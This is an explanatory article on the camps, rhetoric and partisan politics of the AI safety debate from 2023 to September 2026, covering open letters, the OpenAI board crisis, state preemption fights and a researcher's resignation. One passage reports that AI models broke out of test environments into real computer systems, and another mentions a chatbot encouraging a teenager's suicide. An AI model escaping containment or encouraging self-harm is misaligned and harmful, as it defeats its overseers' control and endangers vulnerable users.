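# Political polarisation and rhetoric in the AI safety debate, and their effect on raising new risks

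## The camps in the argument over AI risk, and what polarisation means

The argument over AI risk is a public dispute about how dangerous artificial intelligence is, which dangers matter most, and what governments and companies should do about them. For years it took place in small online and academic circles. It reached a mass audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by September 2026 the American president was angrily taking part in it. The technology keeps changing, so people have to notice each new danger, describe it and get others to listen. The practical question is whether a hostile climate makes that harder by leading people to judge a new warning by who gave it rather than on its merits. Most of the evidence is American and may not apply in countries where AI divides the parties differently, or not at all.

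### Who is arguing

News coverage tends to divide the participants into two opposing camps and a group that joins neither. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP, sets "doomers" against accelerationists and places the big technology companies in a cautious middle group. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) also counts three camps. Neither scheme covers everyone, because at least six overlapping groups now take part.

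AI safety means work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In this debate the harm is often that of advanced systems escaping human control, and at the far end lies extinction risk, or existential risk, the possibility that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces the safety camp to a mailing list of technology enthusiasts in the mid-1990s. One of its prominent voices, the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, at first wanted superhuman AI as fast as possible. By 2001 Yudkowsky was worrying about how to make such a system benevolent, and he now argues for stopping. Much of the money came later, from effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good by evidence and reasoning. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, draws chiefly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and has put more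 than $530 million into the cause since 2016. (It also funds Justen's employer, a centre for AI journalism, as Justen discloses.)

Safety advocates want quite different things. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that some demand an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI, while others want people to realise that the time to act may be running out. The journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people in the field for Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* and found that they generally wanted stronger regulation, along the lines of California's safety law SB 53.

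Critics from AI ethics also want regulation, but for different reasons. AI ethics is work on harms AI already does, such as bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. The field took shape in the mid-2010s, partly through research that exposed racial bias in facial recognition and in software used for prison sentencing. Timnit Gebru, one of its leading figures, studied bias at Google until the company fired her in 2020. Many in this camp hold that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Lennard (2026) repeated this argument in September in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. The camps also differ in temperament. Justen remarks that the typical safety advocate likes technology and enjoys riding in a driverless taxi, while the left-leaning critics on the social network Bluesky tend to despise AI products altogether. However,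 Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, call the opposition between ethics and alignment (the technical work of making AI do what people intend) a false binary that rests on a stereotype of each.

Accelerationists think developers should build AI as fast as they can and that slowing down does more harm than good. Their movement, "effective accelerationism" or e/acc, began on Twitter in late 2022, where an anonymous account preached a duty to follow the "will of the universe" towards ever greater intelligence. Investors such as Marc Andreessen took up a milder version. They argue that delay lets people die whom better technology would have saved, and that safety rules are tools governments can use for control and large companies can use against small ones. Fewer people use the e/acc name now, but Justen finds the same outlook in the "Tech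 Right" around Donald Trump, above all in David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became Trump's AI czar. eNCA also places Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in this camp and notes that its members make their fortunes from AI's success.

Some of the loudest warnings come from people who build the technology. Dario Amodei left OpenAI because, in eNCA's account, he thought the company was not taking AI's potential and dangers seriously enough. He then co-founded Anthropic, which is now a giant itself. Critics call this hypocrisy. Justen sets out the defence that only a company at the frontier can do the necessary research, press its competitors to match its precautions and alert governments when something goes wrong. OpenAI's Sam Altman also warns of danger while speeding up AI development. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), many of the big players want to believe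 two contradictory stories about AI, one in favour of slowing down and cooperating globally, the other in favour of racing China with as few rules as possible.

Populist opponents start from distrust of the companies. On the right, Steve Bannon and Marjorie Taylor Greene worry about jobs, children, and family and religious values. In July 2025 they and the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren opposed a moratorium, sought by Sacks and his allies, that would have punished states for regulating AI. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Qureshi (2026), introducing an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, describes "AI populists" who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to concentrate power. Mostly they protest and vote against data centres, but a few people have turned to violence. Someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and someone fired on the home of a politician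 who had backed a data centre. The concerns of this loose movement range from the immediate to the existential. In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, divides them into "two big buckets", acute harms and long-term threats.

Sceptics of advanced AI doubt a premise that safety advocates and accelerationists share. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that AI is a "normal" technology, transformative in the way electricity was, and oppose treating it as an impending superintelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with the safety advocates Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has for years dismissed their warnings as overblown. eNCA groups LeCun with the accelerationists, but doubting the danger of AI is different from wanting to develop it faster.

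These positions do not fall on a single scale from fear to enthusiasm. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows this with just three camps (doomers, boosters and "realists", who care about present risks). Doomers and realists agree that AI poses serious risks and that boosters play them down. Realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be a big worry now. Doomers and boosters agree that progress is extremely quick and that human-level AI may be only years away. On almost every important issue, two camps agree against the third, but which two depends on the issue. As Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) observed, everyone professes to support "AI safety", much as everyone supports "election integrity", but they mean different things by it.

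### The word "doomer"

Outside AI, a doomer is a pessimist, often someone who thinks climate change can't be stopped. In the AI debate, people apply the word to a range of researchers, from those who find extinction plausible enough to prepare for to those who think it almost certain but still worth resisting. Hardly anyone holds the view the word most naturally suggests, that doom is inevitable and effort pointless. Rob Bensinger, who writes on AI risk, has proposed separate names by probability: "AGI-wary" for people who put the chance of catastrophe between 2 and 20%, "AGI-alarmed" for 20 to 80%, and "AGI-grim" above that. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do whatever humans can.) The names have not caught on, and they would not stop people from confusing how likely someone thinks disaster is with what that person wants done. Someone who puts the risk at 5% may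 want AI development halted, while someone who puts it at 50% may take a job at an AI company because they would rather a careful developer built the technology than a careless one.

In practice, people apply the word "doomer" even more widely. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* counts policy organisations such as Americans for Responsible Innovation among the "AI Doomer lobbyists and activists". The news channel eNCA treats Amodei as the best representative of the doomers inside the industry. Yet Amodei, in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, urges readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who shares Amodei's worry about AI, replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that this was a slur, or at minimum an ad hominem attack.

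Few of the people labelled doomers use the word for themselves. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist who has studied safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, told TechTarget (*Beyond AI doomerism*) that he had never heard one of them do so, and Lovely writes that many would rather call themselves advocates for AI safety. Emmett Shear is an exception, though he placed himself in both of the camps that newspapers describe. According to Dazed (2023), he called himself a doomer in an August 2023 post, a few months before he very briefly ran OpenAI, but said in the same post that he was "basically e/acc on literally everything except" the attempt to build human-level AI.

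Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told TechTarget that the word "doomer" is "basically a group signifier", which places the speaker in one group and the listener in another. That makes it useful in politics. Sacks declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, and has since spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). People who use the word without malice can fairly say that the safety camp has never settled on another name for its most worried members. But even their use of it does harm, because it turns an estimate, which people can revise on new evidence, into an identity, which they give up much less readily.

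### Disagreement, hostility and partisanship

"Polarisation" has two meanings. Issue polarisation happens when political groups' positions on a question move further apart. It would occur if Democrats came to favour licences for AI developers and Republicans came to oppose them, after years in which both parties were divided internally. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the people on the other side, whatever their positions. An accelerationist who refuses to read a paper on deceptive AI because a "doomer" wrote it shows affective polarisation, and so does a safety advocate who assumes that every critic is paid to disagree.

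Most people have no time to work out a view on AI oversight, and many adopt someone else's. An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure that tells followers what their side believes. Trump gave one in posts on 14 September 2026. Basu reports that he placed AI doomerism among the "hoaxes", alongside climate change and the Russia investigation, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. A supporter who had never thought about AI could learn from those posts which side was theirs. Polls and experiments can test whether supporters actually follow such cues. The speaker's identity is one possible partisan trigger, meaning a feature of an issue that sets off party loyalties.

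An emerging risk is a possible harm that people have noticed but that nobody has yet measured well, or that few accept. Matthew and Maria Raine testified to Congress in September 2025 about their 16-year-old son, who had taken his own life after a chatbot encouraged him. They described a grave case, but had no figure for how often such cases occur. If a hostile climate does damage anywhere, it should be to the discussion of risks like this, because the evidence is thin and listeners rely on what they think of the messenger.

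A debate can have disagreement, hostility or partisanship without the other two, though commentators often conflate them. The best evidence about disagreement comes from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The researchers used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic conclusions about extinction risk with pessimistic ones by other speakers. Of 9,182 pairs, 82% were contradictory. Claims about causes made up 40% of the roots of these contradictions, forecasts 26%, current facts 19% and values only 11%. LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree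 about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether anyone could recover from a failure.

The method relies on inferring values that speakers leave unstated. Podcast guests are also more patient than people on social media, so these figures describe the argument among experts and are little guide to the public one. They do show that people can contradict each other almost completely while wanting the same things. Opponents can also disagree politely. For example, the team behind "AI 2027", a cautionary forecast, wrote a joint article with Narayanan and Kapoor about where they agree and disagree.

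Groups that disagree much less can also be hostile to each other. Yudkowsky's circle and the network around Coefficient Giving both expect powerful AI within about a decade, both fear that it will end badly, and are not divided by political party. Justen nonetheless describes "open wounds" and persistent online attacks between the two. Anthropic is one source of conflict, because one side considers it hypocritical and the other sees a cautious company that may prevent disaster.

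A voter who supports a position on AI regulation only because their party holds it is being partisan, even if they haven't thought about the issue and don't dislike anyone. The fight over the 2025 moratorium was heated but largely not partisan, since party affiliation barely predicted people's positions.

Different kinds of disagreement need different remedies. Accumulating evidence can shift a dispute over forecasts, and research can narrow a dispute over causes. Koçak and colleagues warn that such disputes may harden into conflicts of identity and value, and more data would do little to resolve those.

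There are four competing explanations for the hostility. The first is that safety advocates exaggerated the risks and provoked a backlash. The second is that money is behind it, with each side accusing the other of being a paid campaign. The third, held by ethics critics, is that talk of extinction obscured present harms and set potential allies against each other. The fourth concerns how safety advocates speak, which they disagree about themselves. Some believe that blunt talk of extinction drives listeners away, and others that years of softened language left the public unprepared and suspicious. More than one of these explanations could be true, and they call for different responses, since calmer language, for example, would not stop a paid campaign.

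## How the debate turned hostile, 2023 to mid-2026

### Two open letters

The public campaign to slow AI down began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 "for at least 6 months", and on governments to impose a pause if the labs would not agree to a public and verifiable one. During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce.

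The letter does not contain the word "extinction". Its questions range from propaganda and the loss of jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", to machine minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The first footnote cites both a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of language models and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, so the drafters seem to have hoped for support from the ethics and safety camps alike.

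Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first week, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was itself building large models. The count later passed 31,000, but it is a poor measure of agreement. Future of Life Institute (2023) conceded that not every signatory agreed with the whole letter, and that someone had maliciously added false names after the text leaked early.

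Ethics researchers objected almost at once that the letter gave too much space to speculative dangers and too little to the harms AI companies were already doing, as Bristow and colleagues recount. Some called the fear of extinction a fetish, or pseudo-religious. Their opponents dismissed work on bias as "pet issues" and complained that they had asked for arguments and got insults. Yudkowsky, who thought a six-month pause was far too short, accepted airstrikes on rogue data centres in an article for *Time*. The hostility was among people who wanted AI companies to be more careful, and it had little to do with Democrats and Republicans.

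Two months later, the *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, cut the appeal to one sentence. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no demand that anyone stop doing anything, so people who ran AI companies could sign it comfortably. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, along with Hinton, Bengio, professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and two co-founders of Musk's company xAI.

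The statement came close to consensus on one narrow point. The heads of three leading labs and the two most cited computer scientists in the world agreed that extinction was a real enough possibility to work against, though Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement was a single short sentence that left open what anyone should do, so a person who wanted research stopped and a person who wanted a larger safety budget could both sign it.

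The center explained in a preamble why the statement was so short. It wrote that people can find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the gravest dangers of advanced AI, and that a short statement with well-known names would show them that others shared their concerns. So some people felt that speaking up was risky even when the idea was at its most respectable, months before Andreessen's manifesto. Later hostility may have added to a risk that people already felt.

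### The accelerationist reply

Effective accelerationism was then about a year old. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces the name to a May 2022 tweet by the pseudonymous "Beff Jezos", who described it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, quoted in *Effective accelerationism [e/acc]* (2023), wrote that members bonded in group chats over memes and a "shared scorn" for "doomers" and "decels" (people who want to slow technology down, from "deceleration").

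Mother Jones traces the movement from those anonymous accounts to Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. The manifesto drew enough attention that the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein rebutted it in his first column after a three-month book leave. Most of it praises technology and free markets. Andreessen also argues that AI could prevent many common causes of death, such as car crashes and pandemics. In a passage that Fortune (2023) quoted, he concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die whom AI would have saved is "a form of murder".

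The argument needs a premise that Andreessen does not defend, namely that faster AI will save more people than it kills. Safety advocates deny exactly that. Calling the other side's policy murder also turns a disagreement over forecasts into an accusation. People can be wrong about a forecast and remain respectable, but there is not much to discuss with an accomplice to murder. (Safety advocates face a similar temptation, since anyone who thinks haste may kill everybody can easily come to see a hasty engineer as a menace.)

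Near the end of his manifesto, Andreessen included what Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) called an enemies list. It gives "existential risk" as one name for a "mass demoralization campaign", along with "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". Ethics researchers and safety advocates had spent the spring denouncing each other, but Andreessen treated them as a single enemy. He also grouped them with ESG, the environmental and social standards for investors that American conservatives were already attacking. Axios pointed out that his own firm had a code of ethics, and that he sat on the board of Meta, which employed a large trust and safety staff. It suggested, as a charitable reading, that he thought sound ideas had gone too far. It also observed that Silicon Valley's investors were "taking sides".

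### The OpenAI board crisis

People in the debate found someone to blame a month later, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The four remaining directors were the company's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner of a Georgetown University think tank. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that by the following Monday Microsoft had offered Altman a new research division, and more than 95% of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to quit. On 21 November the company agreed to take Altman back.

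The board's announcement contained no example of what Altman had concealed, so other explanations circulated. Sutskever told staff that the board had acted to make sure OpenAI built AI "that benefits all of humanity". Some took this to mean that Altman had been moving too fast. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, then ruled out safety as a reason, and so did Emmett Shear, whom the board had just appointed interim chief executive.

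Critics in the industry attacked the board before it was clear why it had acted. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had just "torched $80B of value", as Fortune (2023) reported. His phrase lumps together a charitable movement (EA), an insult ("decel") and a field of research (AI safety). Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote in Khosla Ventures' *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence* that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism might have deprived the world of free doctors and nearly free tutors.

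The charge had some basis. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) set out the connections. Toner and McCauley held leading positions in organisations that Dustin Moskovitz's money supported, and D'Angelo sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company. OpenAI had told a journalist in September that none of its directors were effective altruists. The movement's reputation had already suffered because Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its most famous adherents, had defrauded the customers of his cryptocurrency exchange. Even Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had given millions to the cause, concluded that the world should not rely on voluntary arrangements of the kind OpenAI had. Semafor's reporter also argued that the safety field as a whole had cut itself off from outside expertise, and that its members warned of AI-assisted bioterrorism, for instance, but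 rarely consulted the people who had worked on biosecurity for years.

However, the "safety coup" was probably the wrong explanation for Altman's firing. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of worry about the pace of development. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust. OpenAI's reconstituted board commissioned the review and had some reason to prefer an explanation based on personal relations, but Shear had said much the same within two days of the firing. Altman and Sutskever, who helped remove him, had also both signed the extinction statement in May 2023, so they did not differ over whether the risk was real.

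The review came four months later, too late to displace the first account of the crisis. Platformer had written during the crisis that it made "AI safety folks" look like "laughingstocks" and that social media was sorting people into "warring fandoms". This was one journalist's impression of the industry, and most Americans had probably never heard of effective altruism. But within the industry, a person who raised a safety concern now risked sounding like a member of the faction that had nearly destroyed OpenAI, even if they had no tie to it.

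### "Safety" as a party word

Partisan conflict over AI "safety" first centred on the political opinions of chatbots rather than on the harm advanced systems might do. Axios reported on this new partisan battlefield in June 2024, prompted by the noisy departure of the head of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which was responsible for preventing such harm.

AI companies had trained their models on nearly the whole internet, including its falsehoods and abuse. Retraining them would have taken months and cost a great deal, so the companies added guardrails, which were crude filters and adjustments meant to suppress the worst output. An image generator tuned too strongly to show professionals of every race could produce an all-Black group portrait when asked for America's founding fathers. Many on the right took such results as proof that the big companies were building "woke" AI. Musk led an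 effort to redefine AI safety as the removal of these guardrails, arguing that AI "should not be taught to lie".

A year earlier, Musk had been the best-known signatory of the pause letter. His two positions were consistent, because "safety" meant controlling powerful machines in one case and policing speech in the other. But a conservative who took "AI safety" to mean censorship may have distrusted a warning about bioweapons before listening to it. Scepticism about the more distant dangers did not yet divide along party lines. LeCun, whom Axios also quoted, objected that nobody had "a hint of a design" for a machine as clever as a house cat. Democrats also disagreed among themselves about regulation, and that September California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the safety bill SB 1047.

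### Vance in Paris

After Donald Trump returned to office, the American government became openly suspicious of the word "safety". Britain had hosted the first in a series of international meetings on AI as a "safety" summit in November 2023, but France called the third, in February 2025, an "action" summit. Vice President JD Vance said there that he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" but to talk about "AI opportunity", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as later saying that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety".

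Vance told foreign leaders that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it took off, that AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that the administration would keep AI's growth "pro-worker". He argued that restrictions would unfairly favour companies already at the top, but he did not try to refute the arguments about extinction. He also contrasted protecting a child from a predator on the internet with stopping an adult from reading an opinion that a government considers misinformation. The speech continued the 2024 quarrel about guardrails. RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025), a sympathetic account, also recorded his concession that some safety concerns remain.

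Supporters and opponents of regulation could agree on what the speech meant. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed a "full-throated rejection" of European caution. Fox News reported that the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration in favour of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that 60 other countries had signed. Britain had a Labour government at the time, so declining to sign was not a purely right-wing act. For Republicans, though, the speech was an elite cue from near the top of their party that associated talk of safety with Europeans and censors. In June the administration dropped "Safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute.

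### The 99 to 1 vote

Many Republican officials did not follow the cue. In the summer of 2025, allies of the technology industry in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's tax and spending bill. This was an attempt at preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed the moratorium, and it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta. Google and OpenAI also wanted Congress to take AI regulation away from the states, according to Morgan and Shepardson's Reuters report *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). The companies argued that different rules in every state would hold back innovation.

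Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from the committee's Democrats, also lists as opponents 40 state attorneys general and organisations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. The two accounts differ on what states stood to lose. Morgan and Shepardson write that the Senate version would only have barred states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million infrastructure fund. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said it put $42 billion of broadband money at risk.

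The day before the vote, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn agreed on a compromise with Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee. The ban would have lasted five years, and states could still have protected children online and artists' voices if their laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal and proposed striking the whole provision. Thom Tillis, a Republican, was the only senator who voted to keep it.

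The vote count overstates the agreement. If Tillis cast the only vote for the ban, Cruz must have voted against a provision he had been negotiating to save the day before, presumably because he could see it would fail. Still, agreement across parties was unusual in the Senate, which passed the rest of the bill that day by 51 votes to 50. Those who celebrated talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, was glad that states could "protect our kids". These statements don't appear to have mentioned extinction, but people who feared it benefited from the result, because states kept the power to pass laws on catastrophic risk. California did so in September, when it enacted SB 53.

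### Divisions in both parties

The vote exposed a division on the right that persisted into 2026. Technology investors wanted AI to be developed quickly and had influence with the president. Patheos' *AI as Political Issue* lists what Trump had done for the industry, including the $500 billion Stargate infrastructure project and permission to build data centres on federal land. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who proposed a "Citizen Bill of Rights" for AI, opposed this policy, as did Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri. Many of their voters did not believe Vance's promise in Paris that AI "will never replace human beings".

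Trump kept pushing for preemption, and in December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't override a state law as an act of Congress can, so the White House still needed legislation.

Democrats were divided too. Newsom and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, courted AI companies for jobs and investment. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, was the most prominent figure on the other side. His main charge was that billionaires would gain from AI at workers' expense. In an October 2025 report from committee staff, he warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, and in December he called for a national moratorium on new data centres.

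Some party strategists wanted all Democrats to talk this way. Patheos quotes an article by Calder McHugh in *Politico*, in which pollsters, consultants and elected officials urged the party to be "proudly, loudly, without reservations, anti-AI" and to campaign on electricity bills and lost jobs. Most Democratic politicians stayed quiet, in part because both parties depend on donations from the technology industry. (Patheos is a blog and not always reliable. It also says that Trump's tax bill blocks state AI laws, but the Senate removed that provision.) If Democrats had taken this advice, AI would have become partisan by a quite different route from the one Vance opened. Voters would have learnt that their party opposed the technology, without necessarily learning about its more distant dangers.

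Safety advocates adapted to these new allies. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, dated September 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. This is a far stricter demand than the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, yet more than 134,000 people have signed the statement, over four times as many as signed the letter. The Center for AI Safety described the statement's supporters as a "bipartisan coalition". The institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* followed in March 2026. While the pause letter focused on audits and on who controls large amounts of computing power, the declaration uses the language of dignity, liberty, communities and power in "unaccountable institutions", which a supporter of either Bannon or Sanders might use.

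### Preemption returns

Preemption returned to the House of Representatives in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. The bipartisan proposal would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. In return for the freeze, the federal government would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The 2025 moratorium had offered the states no such oversight in exchange.

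The offer won little support from the groups it needed. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, even though a Democrat had co-written it, and unions and consumer groups opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety organisation's complaint that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". By the end of August, Congress had still not overridden state AI laws. In mid-September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that combined preemption with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. The argument in Congress had moved from whether Washington should regulate advanced AI at all to how much federal regulation would win the states' consent.

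### What was partisan by August 2026

Political scientists call opinions ideologically sorted when a person's view on one question predicts their views on others. Bristow and colleagues warn that high sorting makes people easier to stereotype and conflicts more destructive. They cite climate change and the coronavirus pandemic as problems where political division damaged the response. Opinions on AI were only partly sorted in the summer of 2026.

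Vocabulary had divided along party lines more than any other part of the debate. "AI safety" and "guardrails" now suggested censorship to many conservatives, and the executive branch avoided the label "safety". Support for the industry was also becoming a mark of loyalty to Trump, which gave Democrats a reason to oppose the industry whatever they thought of the technology.

Opinion on particular policies divided much less along party lines. Republican governors had defended the right of states to regulate, while Democratic governors competed for data centres. Protecting children from chatbots had support almost everywhere. Neither party had an agreed position on extinction risk, and people from both signed the demand to prohibit superintelligence. Bristow and colleagues use the term "surprising validators" for people whose support makes an idea credible to a group that would otherwise dismiss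 it. Bannon could be one for Republicans and Sanders for the left. Republicans who listened to Vance and those who listened to Bannon would have formed opposite ideas of what their side believed.

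## September 2026: a resignation, a presidential attack and an accord

In September 2026 a researcher's resignation brought the fear of human extinction from AI to prime-time television. Six days later President Trump called that fear a hoax and told his supporters directly which side of the AI argument to take. Fifteen days after that, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with him. The episode is the best-documented case of a hostile response to a warning about AI.

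### The resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September and explained why in seven posts on X that evening. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly", and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) also quoted his prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire real power.

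Coxon's most alarming claim was that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the ...". He wrote that senior people softened this for the press while admitting their fear in private. He was well placed to report what his colleagues believed, but he hardly argued that they were right. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), quotes his explanation of Anthropic's conduct. He said its staff understand the stakes but feel they must get there first because they think nobody else will act responsibly. Coxon thought the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

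He sounded more measured the next day, in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He called the word "doom" "kind of silly". He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. This is hard to reconcile with the charge that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he meant that joining the race is irresponsible however careful a company is.

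Critics quickly focused on how little time Coxon had spent at Anthropic. His thread mentioned three years of research at both companies, which was accurate but easy to misread, since nearly all of it was at OpenAI. Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduced a reply in which the political analyst Ian Bremmer was surprised that anyone could reach so definite a conclusion "after six weeks on the job". paddo repeats a report that Coxon joined in July, which would make it about two months. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) suggested that some of the false figures came from an inaccurate AI-generated profile of Coxon. Coxon's figure of four months is the most direct evidence, though it is his own account. A short stay would limit what he knew about Anthropic's precautions,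 but it matters less for his claim about what researchers believe, which other people could confirm or deny.

He also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he did not stand to profit from a rise in the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to raise their price.

### Why this warning spread

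Coxon's first post had more than 115 million views by the next day and 169 million by 13 September, though one reader can account for many views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared this with earlier warnings. Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's superalignment team, drew 6.1 million views when he resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Mrinank Sharma drew about a million when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". Both gave much the same message as Coxon and were better placed to judge safety work.

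This time people still working at the companies agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied within 90 minutes that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His reply drew about 40 million views. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar statements from nine researchers and executives, including Coxon. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that this was "a common sentiment amongst my peers" there and at Google DeepMind, where she used to work. Her colleague Drake Thomas promised that the fear was real and not "galaxy brained marketing". Zeteo, a left-wing outlet, mocked most of them, asking why they had taken so long and whether Thomas's colleagues would really give up their shares once the company went public.

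paddo thinks these replies explain the thread's reach, because they turned one man's claim into a disclosure. But there are other candidates. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Public opinion had also turned against data centres that spring, so people who were already angry with the industry had a new reason to be. Coxon had help with publicity too. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that write on AI policy shared it within 15 minutes.

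Comparing Coxon with Sharma can't show which of these advantages mattered most, because Sharma lacked nearly all of them. Lichtenberg also raises a less flattering explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible to others. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's 169 million views do not make him more credible than Sharma.

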